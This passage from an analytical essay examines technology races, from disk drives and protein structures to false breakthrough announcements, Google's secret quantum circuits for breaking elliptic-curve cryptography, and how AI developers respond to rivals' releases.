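Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found more evidence of competition among makers of computer disk drives. Firms that trailed the leader were more likely to innovate than the leader, even after he controlled for technological opportunity, financing constraints and firms entering or leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker for firms that made drives for their own computers. These results are consistent with followers trying harder, but a leader might also innovate less for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

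The economist Mitsuru Igami estimated the importance of one such reason, using data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. A new product takes sales from a firm's existing products, so established firms have more to lose from it than newcomers do. He found that this explained at least 51% of established firms' delay in innovating after newcomers did. Much of the catching up in this industry may therefore have happened because leaders were protecting old products, rather than because followers sped up in response to rivals.

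### Hurried work in structural biology

The best evidence that competition lowers quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually crystallize the protein, fire X-rays at the crystals and fit a model to the results. Before publishing, they must deposit the structure in the public Protein Data Bank, which records dates and objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used 20,434 of these structures, each the first of its kind.

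They predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein structure from facts known before the work began, such as the species and how many papers already discussed the protein. They compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. About 6% of the unpromising structures were in a race, meaning that two teams had finished the same protein before either published. Promising structures were about four percentage points more likely to be in a race. Scientists also completed the promising structures about two and a half months faster, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

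Promising proteins might be harder to model. To check this, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded consortia whose job was to map many proteins. The consortia published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they had less reason to be first. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. If difficulty affects both groups equally, competition made ordinary laboratories finish promising structures more than four months sooner and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

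A survey experiment supports this interpretation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. Those who read that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that one was very unlikely. The group facing a likely rival also planned slightly fewer quality checks, with a score 3.4% lower. More than 8,000 researchers in a range of fields gave broadly similar answers, though people may not do what they say they would.

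Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality by depositing better versions of the protein structures. But unlike genome laboratories, which could fill the gaps in a draft, they usually had to grow new crystals and repeat the experiment, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein put the total cost of such repeats since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

### Why the results differ

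The simplest explanation, that people race when the winner takes everything, fits drug research but not structural biology. Drug research can reward many competitors. By 1999 there were at least 12 blood-pressure drugs of a single type, and a patient who does badly on one may do well on another. But losers are rewarded in structural biology too. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), by the same economists, examined 1,611 races and found that the losing paper still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

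The 822 scientists whom Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated the harm from losing a race to publish. They thought the loser would get 59% fewer citations than the winner, when the actual figure was 21%. They also put the chance of a rival publishing first, after they had submitted their own paper, at 27%, when it was about 3%. An exaggerated fear of losing can therefore lead to a race even when the prize is fairly small.

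Secrecy helps keep such fears alive. Structural biologists rarely share results before publication, and most who lose a race learn of their rival near the end of the project. Because researchers cannot see that they are far behind, they all have reason to hurry rather than give up. In the genome race, by contrast, each side knew the other's target date and could set its own to match. Disk-drive makers could buy a rival's product and measure it, so followers knew how far behind they were.

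A rival's advance can speed up a race only if competitors are also able to work faster. Structural biologists can stop improving a model at any time and deposit it. The genome project could buy more machines and postpone the finishing work. Drug companies had less room to react, because they seldom start or stop research programmes and their budgets change little over three to five years. Skipping the last few months of careful work also gains nothing if progress depends on a lucky discovery.

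AI developers only partly meet these conditions. Several companies sell competing models, and customers can switch or use more than one, so the commercial prize is more like the one in drug research than a single patent. But developers' beliefs about the prize matter more than how it is actually divided, and some expect the first company to build self-improving AI to gain a permanent lead. They may race even if they are as wrong about this as the biologists were about citations.

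AI developers can test a competitor's model on the day it comes out, much as disk-drive makers could test a new drive, but they cannot see models the competitor has not released. They can therefore speed up in response to an advance they have seen or one they only imagine.

Some stages of AI work can be hurried more than others. New data centres take a long time to build, however hard a developer's staff work. Testing before release is much easier to shorten, since managers can decide on any day that a model is ready. Releasing an early version and improving it later resembles publishing the draft genome, and may do little harm if the faults are ordinary. But if a developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download, it cannot take back the copies when it finds a dangerous fault.

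## Can a false or exaggerated announcement start a race?

AI developers may believe that a competitor is ahead when it isn't. Governments have made the same mistake several times, and those cases help separate the effect of news from the effect of technology. A breakthrough that never happened cannot give a rival a better machine or a design to copy, so if the rival speeds up in response, the cause must be belief or publicity.

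### Argentina's fusion reactor, 1951

On 24 March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved "the controlled liberation of atomic energy" without uranium. He meant controlled nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun. According to *Proyecto Huemul*, an account by the international fusion project ITER, he promised energy in half-litre bottles, like milk. The claim came from Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born scientist who had fed hydrogen into an electric arc in a secret laboratory on Huemul Island, in the Andes.

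Physicists began dismissing the claim almost at once. George Gamow called it 95% propaganda. Fusion needs tens of millions of degrees, and an arc like Richter's reaches perhaps 100,000. Perón took longer to lose faith. In September 1952 he sent a panel to the island, and one member, the physicist José Balseiro, showed with rough calculations that the method could not work (Luzuriaga, 2005, *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*). In January 1953, Physics Today relayed a newspaper report that all 300 workers had lost their jobs and that the government had arrested Richter. Winterberg (2003), in *Ronald Richter, Genius or Nut?*, defended some of Richter's ideas as similar to American work of the time, but the Americans were also far from having a reactor.

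The news still had an effect at Princeton. The astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer saw that Richter's device could not get hot enough, and began to wonder how magnetic fields might hold a very hot gas in place for longer. He designed the stellarator, a tube twisted into a figure eight, and presented it to the US Atomic Energy Commission on 11 May. On 1 July, 99 days after Perón's announcement, the commission gave him $50,000 for a year's work, or about $600,000 in 2024 money, according to Hammett (2024), in *Lyman Spitzer's Legacy of Innovation in the Quest for Fusion Energy*. Stix (1998), who had built stellarators under Spitzer, wrote in *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton* that Richter's work had no value but that the reports were "an important stimulus".

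Whether or not Spitzer believed Richter, the news gave him a problem to think about, and its notoriety helped him get a hearing in Washington. Hammett suspects that the story of Spitzer inventing the stellarator on a ski lift is partly apocryphal. In a letter printed in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton and Fusion Energy*, a physicist who had lunch with Spitzer soon after the trip remembered him explaining the figure-eight tube. This supports the timing, though the letter does not mention Argentina. Spitzer had also been studying hot gas between the stars for years, so he was unusually well prepared to respond to the news.

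The Soviet case differs because the fusion plan came before the news about Richter. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) combines a participant's history with documents from the Russian presidential archive. Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm worked out a magnetic reactor in the autumn of 1950, and the plan reached Lavrentiy Beria in February 1951. In mid-April, a minister stormed into Igor Kurchatov's office with a magazine article about Richter. Kurchatov contacted Beria, who urgently convened a panel, and Stalin signed a detailed resolution on 5 May.

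Perón's announcement did not start the Soviet programme, because on 5 April, before Kurchatov saw the article, Stalin approved an order to build a laboratory model. Vitaly Shafranov, who joined the project in 1952, writes that the announcement stimulated the official programmes in both countries. It may have brought forward the May resolution, which ordered factories to supply the researchers, but nobody knows by how much.

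Both governments were also racing to build hydrogen bombs, and a fusion reactor could have made material for them. Shafranov considers the wish not to fall behind in weapons the main reason for both fusion programmes. The two governments were already worried about each other when Perón made his claim, and it might have had little effect if they hadn't been.

British researchers had been experimenting with fusion since the 1940s but could not get money for a large machine until news of the American funding helped their case. In January 1958 they announced that the machine, ZETA, had heated gas to about 3.5 million degrees, but they were mistaken. Meanwhile, Shafranov and a colleague had guessed from newspaper reports that ZETA resembled a Soviet design, later called the tokamak. Their guess was also wrong, but their analysis helped the team planning a larger tokamak.

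That tokamak reached about 11 million degrees in 1968. Many foreign physicists doubted the result, so the Soviet team invited British specialists to bring five tons of equipment and measure the temperature. After they confirmed it in 1969, Princeton copied the method, converting its largest stellarator into a tokamak in four months. A false claim can also increase a rival's effort, as one did in 1951 when it led Americans to fund an idea of their own, but it doesn't reveal which methods work.

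### Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1982

Unlike Perón, Japan's trade ministry announced a plan rather than a result, but foreigners reacted almost as if the work were already done. At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japanese researchers described a new generation of computers that would reason from stored knowledge, translate languages and converse with people. A new institute began the ten-year project in April 1982.

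In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing, and called for a national response. Feigenbaum knew the field as well as anyone, but he had also co-founded companies that sold AI software, so he had a commercial interest in the alarm. Three large public programmes followed:

| Programme | Budget | Outcome |
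|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–1992) | Reports of up to $850 million; about $400 million spent | Fast machines for logical reasoning, with almost no market |
| Strategic Computing (United States, 1983–1993) | $600 million planned for five years; about $1 billion spent in ten | Useful research, but none of the promised machine intelligence |
| Alvey (Britain, 1983–1988) | £350 million, including £200 million from the government | Better links between firms and universities; no successor of similar size |
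| ESPRIT (European Community, 1984–1998) | 1.5 billion ecus for the first five years, half of it public | Renewed several times, then absorbed into wider programmes |

Alvey is the clearest reaction to the Japanese plan. A British delegation attended the Tokyo conference, and within months the government appointed a committee, which recommended a programme with the plan in mind. ESPRIT had older roots, because the European commissioner Étienne Davignon had begun bringing the largest electronics firms together before the conference. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman trace much of the American programme to the ideas of Robert Kahn, an official at the Pentagon's research agency. The Japanese project helped the agency sell those ideas to Congress. Evangelista found much the same pattern in American weapons programmes.

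The feared Japanese lead never appeared. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that specialized AI machines lost their advantage, and nobody knew how to give a computer the everyday knowledge that conversation requires. In 1992 the Japanese ministry offered the project's software free to anyone. Japanese computer companies still did well. In 1990 Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer manufacturer and a participant in Alvey.

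### The German atomic bomb

Allied scientists came to fear a German atomic bomb without any announcement that Germany was building one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and many of the physicists who later worked for the Allies were refugees who knew how able their former colleagues were. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. It pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. By 1942 some scientists in Chicago thought Germany was well ahead.

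Germany had a small research effort and no plan to build a bomb. Its army gave up control of the work early in 1942 after concluding that a weapon would not be ready in time for the war. That June, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, agreed to support only modest research on a reactor. German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans managed in December 1942. Germany spent roughly a thousandth of the $2 billion that the United States did. The US Army took over the American project only in the summer of 1942, so the United States spent nearly all of its money after Germany had dropped out of the race.

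In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb, but the Manhattan Project kept accelerating. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned at the end of the year because the German threat that had brought him there was gone. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. He later recalled that colleagues stayed because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers. Most of them had no access to the captured papers. By then the project employed more than 100,000 people, and the government could still use the bomb against Japan. Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

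### The missile gap

After Sputnik, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them. He boasted in November 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. American intelligence agencies kept lowering their estimates of the Soviet force as they learned more:

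| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number in September 1961 | About 4 |

Photographs from the first successful spy satellites, taken from August 1960 onwards, did much to correct the mistake. In September 1961 the United States had about 40 such missiles, more than the Soviet Union had.

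John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the gap did not exist. In March Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and twice the production capacity for the new Minuteman missile. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. The build-up also had other causes. The Air Force wanted up to 3,000 Minutemen, members of Congress wanted contracts for their districts, and planners allowed for a future Soviet expansion. But McNamara admitted in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

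The Soviet build-up eventually came, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Its leaders had several reasons, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Another was surely the American force of more than a thousand missiles, which the United States had built partly because it feared a Soviet lead that did not exist.

### How often are people wrong about being in a race?

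*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) examines the German bomb and the missile gap. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argues that in both cases brilliant, well-meaning people wrongly believed they were racing a totalitarian state for survival. Germany had decided against a large bomb project in 1942, and the Soviet Union had decided against a missile build-up in 1958. In Belfield's view, both American sprints mainly sped up dangerous developments on one side alone.

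The early fears were nevertheless reasonable. In 1939 Germany had the physicists, the uranium and a government that would have used the bomb, and the Allies could not have known what it would decide three years later. The criticism is much stronger for the period after the evidence changed. In both cases, by the time the original reason for hurrying disappeared, the programme had acquired staff, suppliers and new justifications.

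Two cases cannot show how often people overestimate a rival's progress, and governments have also underestimated it. In 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Always doubting a rival's progress would have been a bad rule in that case. Belfield's argument is better taken as a reason to fund good intelligence and to decide, before a programme starts, what evidence would be enough to stop it.

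Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, applied a similar argument to AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Critics pointed out that it cited no evidence that the Chinese government sought such AI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz found that Chinese leaders seemed more interested in particular applications, and warned that an American crash programme could provoke the race it was meant to win. Both sides had little evidence about Chinese intentions, and that evidence is now well over a year old.

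### Overstated quantum claims

Quantum computing has had its own false alarms. In December 2022 a group of Chinese researchers posted a paper suggesting that 372 physical qubits might be enough to break RSA-2048, when the best-known estimate was 20 million. They had used ten qubits to factor a 48-bit number, which an ordinary computer can do instantly. Within two weeks specialists, including Scott Aaronson, objected that the paper gave no reason to expect the quantum part to speed up the calculation for large numbers. On 21 December, two days before the paper appeared, President Biden had signed a law telling agencies to prepare for post-quantum cryptography, so the law was not a reaction to it.

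The QDay Prize produced another case in April 2026. Project Eleven, a company that promotes protection against quantum computers, had offered one bitcoin, then worth about $77,000, for breaking the largest encryption key with Shor's algorithm on a real quantum computer. It announced that the winner had broken a 15-bit elliptic-curve key, "a 512x jump" over the previous public demonstration. The factor of 512 is 2⁹, because the new key was nine bits longer than the earlier six-bit key.

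The software developer Yuval Adam then replaced the quantum computer's output in the winning program with random numbers, and the results were indistinguishable. Gidney (2026) explains why in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*. The method lets an ordinary computer check each candidate answer, and small problems have so few possible answers that random guessing can find the right one. A 15-bit key has at most 32,768 possible values, so 100,000 random guesses would include the right one about 95% of the time. Guessing is hopeless for the 256-bit keys in common use. Gidney had warned the organisers about this risk when he declined to enter, and they accepted his criticism a day after he published it.

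Neither claim is known to have led to a budget or policy decision. One reason may be that outsiders had enough detail to test both quickly, while Richter kept visitors away from his reactor. A government's claim to have a secret codebreaking machine would be harder to refute, and officials would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether it was true. Replacing old encryption sooner would do little harm even if the claim were false, since the work has to be done anyway. Rushing to build a rival machine would be a more expensive mistake. Gidney worries that exaggerated demonstrations will instead make people dismiss the real threat.

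### Did the mistaken races pay off?

Some of these programs left useful technology behind. Shafranov and colleagues credit fusion research with advances in large vacuum systems, superconducting magnets and high-power microwave generators. Most laboratories abandoned the stellarator for the tokamak after 1969, but interest in it has revived. Researchers have used computers to produce much better designs, and Hammett reports good results from a German machine that cost about $1 billion. Strategic Computing helped pay for Carnegie Mellon University's early self-driving vans. An Atlas missile carried John Glenn into orbit in 1962, and the Minuteman II program was among the first large buyers of integrated circuits.

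Governments often would not have paid for all this without a scare, even though they could have. British fusion researchers asked repeatedly for a large machine and got one only after the Americans had funding, and Congress gave computer science more money when Japan seemed about to win.

The consequences of the mistake varied enormously, however. The American response to Perón began with a $50,000 contract, and if the stellarator had been worthless, little would have been lost. The missile gap contributed to an arsenal of some 1,700 long-range missiles that could have destroyed both countries. Mateusz accepts that a mistaken AI race might also yield useful products. Whether the race was worthwhile would depend largely on how much safety effort developers had given up to stay ahead of a nonexistent rival.

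## Does hiding the method of an announced breakthrough slow rivals down?

In March 2026, Google's quantum team announced a way to break elliptic-curve encryption with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods, but kept the method secret. Other researchers learned only that a better method existed and how good it was, so, as with a false breakthrough, they got news but no technology. An outsider matched the result about two months later. The secrecy therefore delayed rivals only a little, and the announcement may have sped them up by more than that.

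### What Google announced

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) estimates that a quantum computer could break the 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography protecting Bitcoin and Ethereum with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Toffoli gates are basic operations that account for most of the running time. On hardware like Google's, either version would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

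The faster version would take about 18 minutes, or nine if the machine did the first half of the calculation in advance. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a new batch of payments. A thief could therefore sometimes see a payment, work out the owner's key and redirect the money before the network recorded it.

Craig Gidney, a member of the team, had found the main improvement in about June 2025. He had published similar results before, but he recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that this time he met resistance. The team compromised by publishing how much computing the attack would require and withholding the circuits, the step-by-step designs for carrying it out.

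Babbush and colleagues worried that detailed designs would help attackers, but they also thought that people who overestimated the resources needed for an attack would put off replacing their encryption. As a standard compromise, computer security researchers wait to publish a flaw until affected users have had time to fix it, usually a few months, or longer for flaws that are hard to fix, such as this one. The team also feared that a resource estimate without evidence could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so it wanted a way to prove the figures. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) report that Google had consulted the US government, and they urge other teams to follow the same practice.

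### What the proof revealed

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Google wrote a program that tests a circuit on 9,024 inputs and counts its qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can run the program because the circuit does arithmetic that also works on ordinary bits. The team ran it on the secret circuits and published short mathematical certificates showing that the circuits had passed. Anyone could check the certificates without seeing the circuits.

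The program chose the inputs using a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so the team could not pick easy ones. A circuit that gave wrong answers 1% of the time would have about one chance in 10³⁹ of passing. The test covered only the most resource-intensive step of the attack, which the full calculation repeats 28 times. The test also revealed two general features of the approach, but Babbush and colleagues did not expect these to surprise anyone.

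The certificates were less reliable than the mathematics behind them because Google's program had bugs. On 17 April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* announced that the security firm had exploited these bugs to produce a valid certificate for a circuit with no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but until then a valid certificate did not prove that a circuit existed. Trail of Bits pointed out that a proof of this kind moves trust from scientific experts to the people who write the software. The firm found the bugs only because Google had published the program.

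### A match within two months

Scott Aaronson predicted the outcome within days of the announcement, writing in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that other groups might soon find the smaller circuit once they knew it existed. One of his readers recalled that in 2017, researchers announced an attack on an ordinary encryption system without giving the details, and someone else worked it out within a week.

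On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a complete design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). It needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's circuits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He released his code so anyone could reproduce the result, and declined to discuss whether Google had been right to withhold its own. The dates of the two papers show that Google's algorithm stayed secret for about two months, though Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that it was only a few days.

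Schrottenloher already had a research programme and had co-authored the design that previously held the record for fewest qubits, which used 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. His new paper cites Google's result and uses it as a benchmark, so the news clearly influenced the work. But he had not published a schedule for finding such a circuit, so nobody can calculate how much time the news saved him.

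The best available comparison is with the period before the announcement, when nobody outside Google published anything comparable for about ten months after Gidney found the improvement. Schrottenloher matched it two months after Google announced it. This suggests that the announcement sped up the work, though he might have been about to try the same approach anyway. Compared with open publication, hiding the circuits delayed him by two months at most. It may have delayed others even less, because a government laboratory that reconstructed the circuits in April would have had no reason to tell anyone.

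### The open contest

The company Eigen Labs launched a public contest on 30 May to improve the most resource-intensive step of the attack. Participants tried to minimise a score, the number of logical qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than 100 contributors, working with AI agents, cut the score by 86% in eight weeks. One of their co-authors, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, had also co-authored the Google paper that withheld the circuits.

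| Design for one step | Date in 2026 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version with fewer gates | 31 March | At most 1,425 | At most 2.1 million | 3.0 billion |
| Contest's starting point | 30 May | 2,715 | 4.0 million | 10.8 billion |
| Schrottenloher, version with fewer gates | 1 June | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |
| Contest's best | 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million | 1.5 billion |
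| Contest's best, adapted for a real attack | After 26 July | 1,162 | 1.7 million | 2.0 billion |

The contest's best score is half of Google's, but the two circuits do different jobs. The contest supplied one input as ordinary bits, while the most efficient form of the attack needs it as qubits. Long and colleagues adapted the circuit to accept qubits, which raised its score to about two thirds of Google's. Google's published figures are upper limits, so its actual circuits may be slightly better than the table shows.

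The contest's tests could also be exploited. Because the test inputs depended on the circuit's fingerprint, participants could keep making harmless changes to a slightly faulty circuit until they got inputs it passed. When Long and colleagues tried the best circuit on 100,000 independent inputs, it failed on 0.19% of them. Over 28 steps, that would give about a 5% chance of failure, which an attacker could overcome by running the attack again. The score also ignores error correction and how many operations can run at once, so halving it does not necessarily halve the number of physical qubits or the running time.

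Most of the contest's progress depended on Schrottenloher's paper. No participant submitted a circuit based on his general approach until he had published it, even though the underlying idea was already in an earlier Google paper. The contest was only two days old and had few participants when his paper appeared, so this is weak evidence about what AI agents could have found alone. Once people and agents had his design, they improved it quickly. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that by October a contest circuit needed 893 qubits while staying within Google's published limit on gates.

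AI will probably make such secrets harder to keep. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed circuits and a separate program checked them. The models substantially improved on the best known circuits in seven of eight tasks, and in the eighth they found a new design for a type of arithmetic that elliptic-curve attacks rely on.

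### Why the secret did not last

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on the day his paper appeared and explained why he had not expected the secret to last the year. One reason was that so few people work on quantum computing that he thought publicity could easily multiply the number working on a particular problem by a hundred. He described the contest as a direct consequence of Google's paper.

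He also thought that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. His example was George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Suppose a six-month search for a better circuit succeeds half the time if one exists. A researcher who sees only a one-in-five chance that it exists can expect one success for every 60 months of work. Proof that it exists cuts this to 12 months, and a search that looked like a waste of time becomes worthwhile. Google's rivals also knew exactly how good a circuit they should be able to find. A zero-knowledge proof strengthens this effect by giving rivals less reason to doubt the announcement.

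Google had also revealed part of the method four months before the announcement, when the team published a paper on a different quantum algorithm. The paper explained how to do multiplication with fewer qubits. Elliptic-curve attacks depend heavily on multiplication, and the team knew that a careful reader could connect the two, as Schrottenloher did.

This makes the case weaker evidence for the effect of an announcement alone, since he had more to work with than the news. But the earlier paper had been public for four months without anyone using it to match Google's circuits. People probably learned from the announcement which problem to work on and that a large improvement was possible, while the earlier paper supplied much of the method. Without that paper, matching the circuits might have taken considerably longer.

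### Publish everything, part of it or nothing?

Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." Aaronson had compared Google's decision with that of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the result. The security experts he most respected replied that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish. They thought that perhaps publication should frighten people who were still using vulnerable systems.

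The company Oratomic published full estimates on the same day as Google, for an attack using 10,000 to 26,000 physical qubits made of atoms. According to PostQuantum's *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, Oratomic argued that withholding the results would slow the whole field, and that credible figures give companies and governments a better basis for planning than speculation.

Partial disclosure is meant to let defenders know what resources an attack would require without showing attackers how to carry it out. Google's announcement did give defenders that warning. But the method stayed secret for only about two months, roughly as long as an ordinary software embargo, while the move to post-quantum cryptography takes years. The delay would therefore have protected very few people even if a suitable quantum computer had already existed. Gidney adds that if such machines did exist, criminals and governments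 could also use the proof to identify whom to threaten for the method.

A breakthrough can stay secret for much longer if nobody announces it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised what became RSA in 1973. Outsiders reinvented it four years later, and GCHQ did not reveal his work until 1997. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not find it until the late 1980s. The comparison with Google's two months is rough, because these were different problems and far fewer people studied cryptography then. It still suggests that rivals take longer when they don't know a breakthrough has been made.

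PostQuantum expects companies and governments to learn from Google's experience and stop announcing such results. Drake expects something similar. *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"*, by realmscape, quotes him advising people to "assume state-of-the-art algorithms will be censored". Defenders would then lose the warning that announcements give them, and might mistake silence for a lack of progress.

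Rivals may also notice the silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

Another option is to warn a few specialists first and publish soon afterwards, as Anthropic did in November 2026 with its theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers it had briefed, posted a digital fingerprint of the paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Another person then used AI models to guess the title, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *Now It Can Be Told*. This did little harm because Anthropic was about to publish anyway, but a long title can reveal a lot about a result.

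For now the case for openness seems stronger, since no existing machine could run the attack and millions of users need time to prepare. That case would weaken if someone were about to finish such a machine, because a better circuit could then help an attacker immediately. Google's team has since published the method behind another improvement. *Quantum attacks on elliptic curve cryptography* (Khattar, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes how at most 13 quantum computers linked by a quantum network could cut the final stage of the attack to about 21 seconds. That paper is about dividing the work between machines, so Google might still withhold a more efficient circuit.

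### Copying a design and building a machine

Schrottenloher could match Google's result with published papers and an ordinary computer. Rivals who have to build something physical usually take much longer. The Soviet Union had a spy's description of the American bomb and the published Smyth Report, but it still needed four years to produce the plutonium and test a bomb.

The same applies to the machine that would run these circuits. With Schrottenloher's design, every company and government can aim for a machine with about 1,200 logical qubits, rather than the more than 2,000 needed for the previous fast design. But the best machines in June 2026 had at most about 100.

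## How quickly do AI developers and states answer each other's breakthroughs?

Copying a new AI model is harder than copying a circuit design but much easier than building a quantum computer. It takes large numbers of chips, which the leading developers already have, and a method, which has often been partly published, so rivals can respond within months. Three episodes have clear enough dates to check whether rivals worked faster in response or only released what they already had.

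| News | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | China's national AI plan, July 2017 | 16 months |
| AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, May 2017 | The same plan | 6 weeks |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Baidu presents Ernie Bot, 16 March 2023 | 106 days |
| ChatGPT | Google opens Bard to the public, 21 March 2023 | 111 days |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek previews a similar model, 20 November 2024 | 69 days |
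| OpenAI's o1-preview | DeepSeek releases R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| DeepSeek's R1 | OpenAI releases o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 11 days |

### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. A year later it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player who led the world rankings, three games to none. Six weeks after that, China's State Council issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised the idea that AlphaGo had been China's "Sputnik moment".

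The Chinese government had already included AI in its "Internet Plus" industrial policy in 2015 and published a three-year AI plan in May 2016. Its national AI strategy came six weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, which is too little time to draft such a document, so that defeat can hardly have caused it. Lee Sedol's defeat is a more likely cause, and professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that it had made a deep impression on officials. The strategy does not mention AlphaGo, but it refers to other countries' AI strategies, and the Obama administration had published one in October 2016. China had set no earlier date for catching up, so there is no previous schedule to compare with the strategy's. AlphaGo probably helped AI gain funding and political priority, which is the weakest of the three meanings of speeding up.

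Chinese companies responded sooner. In March 2017, a year after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, Tencent's program Fine Art won the leading computer Go tournament, which AlphaGo did not enter. DeepMind had described AlphaGo's method in a scientific journal before the Seoul match, so Tencent had a published method to follow as well as news of the result.

### ChatGPT, Google and Baidu

Google presented its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it from the general public, partly because it gave false or offensive answers. Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned a search chatbot and more than 20 other products for that year. Google also meant to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and create a faster route through its ethics reviews.

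Google's chatbot Bard, released in March 2023, ran on a version of LaMDA, so Google responded mainly by releasing existing work sooner. It had not published a launch date to bring forward, but it had held LaMDA back for a year and a half and then released it within four months of a competitor's success. Google may have sped up its development work later. It merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023 and released Gemini, a much stronger model, in December.

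Google is also the clearest case of weaker safety checks. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that the executive in charge of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment by her own team, which had found Bard was not ready. She replied that the decision was not hers alone, and Google said responsible AI remained a priority. Bloomberg relied on employees and internal documents, but its account is consistent with the January plans.

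Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had built language models called Ernie since 2019. Competition led it to announce Ernie Bot sooner than it otherwise would have. Its chief executive, Robin Li, presented the product with recorded demonstrations, admitted that it was not perfect, and said that the market wanted it. Baidu's shares fell sharply during the event. The general public got access only five and a half months later, on 31 August, because new Chinese rules required a security review first.

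### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

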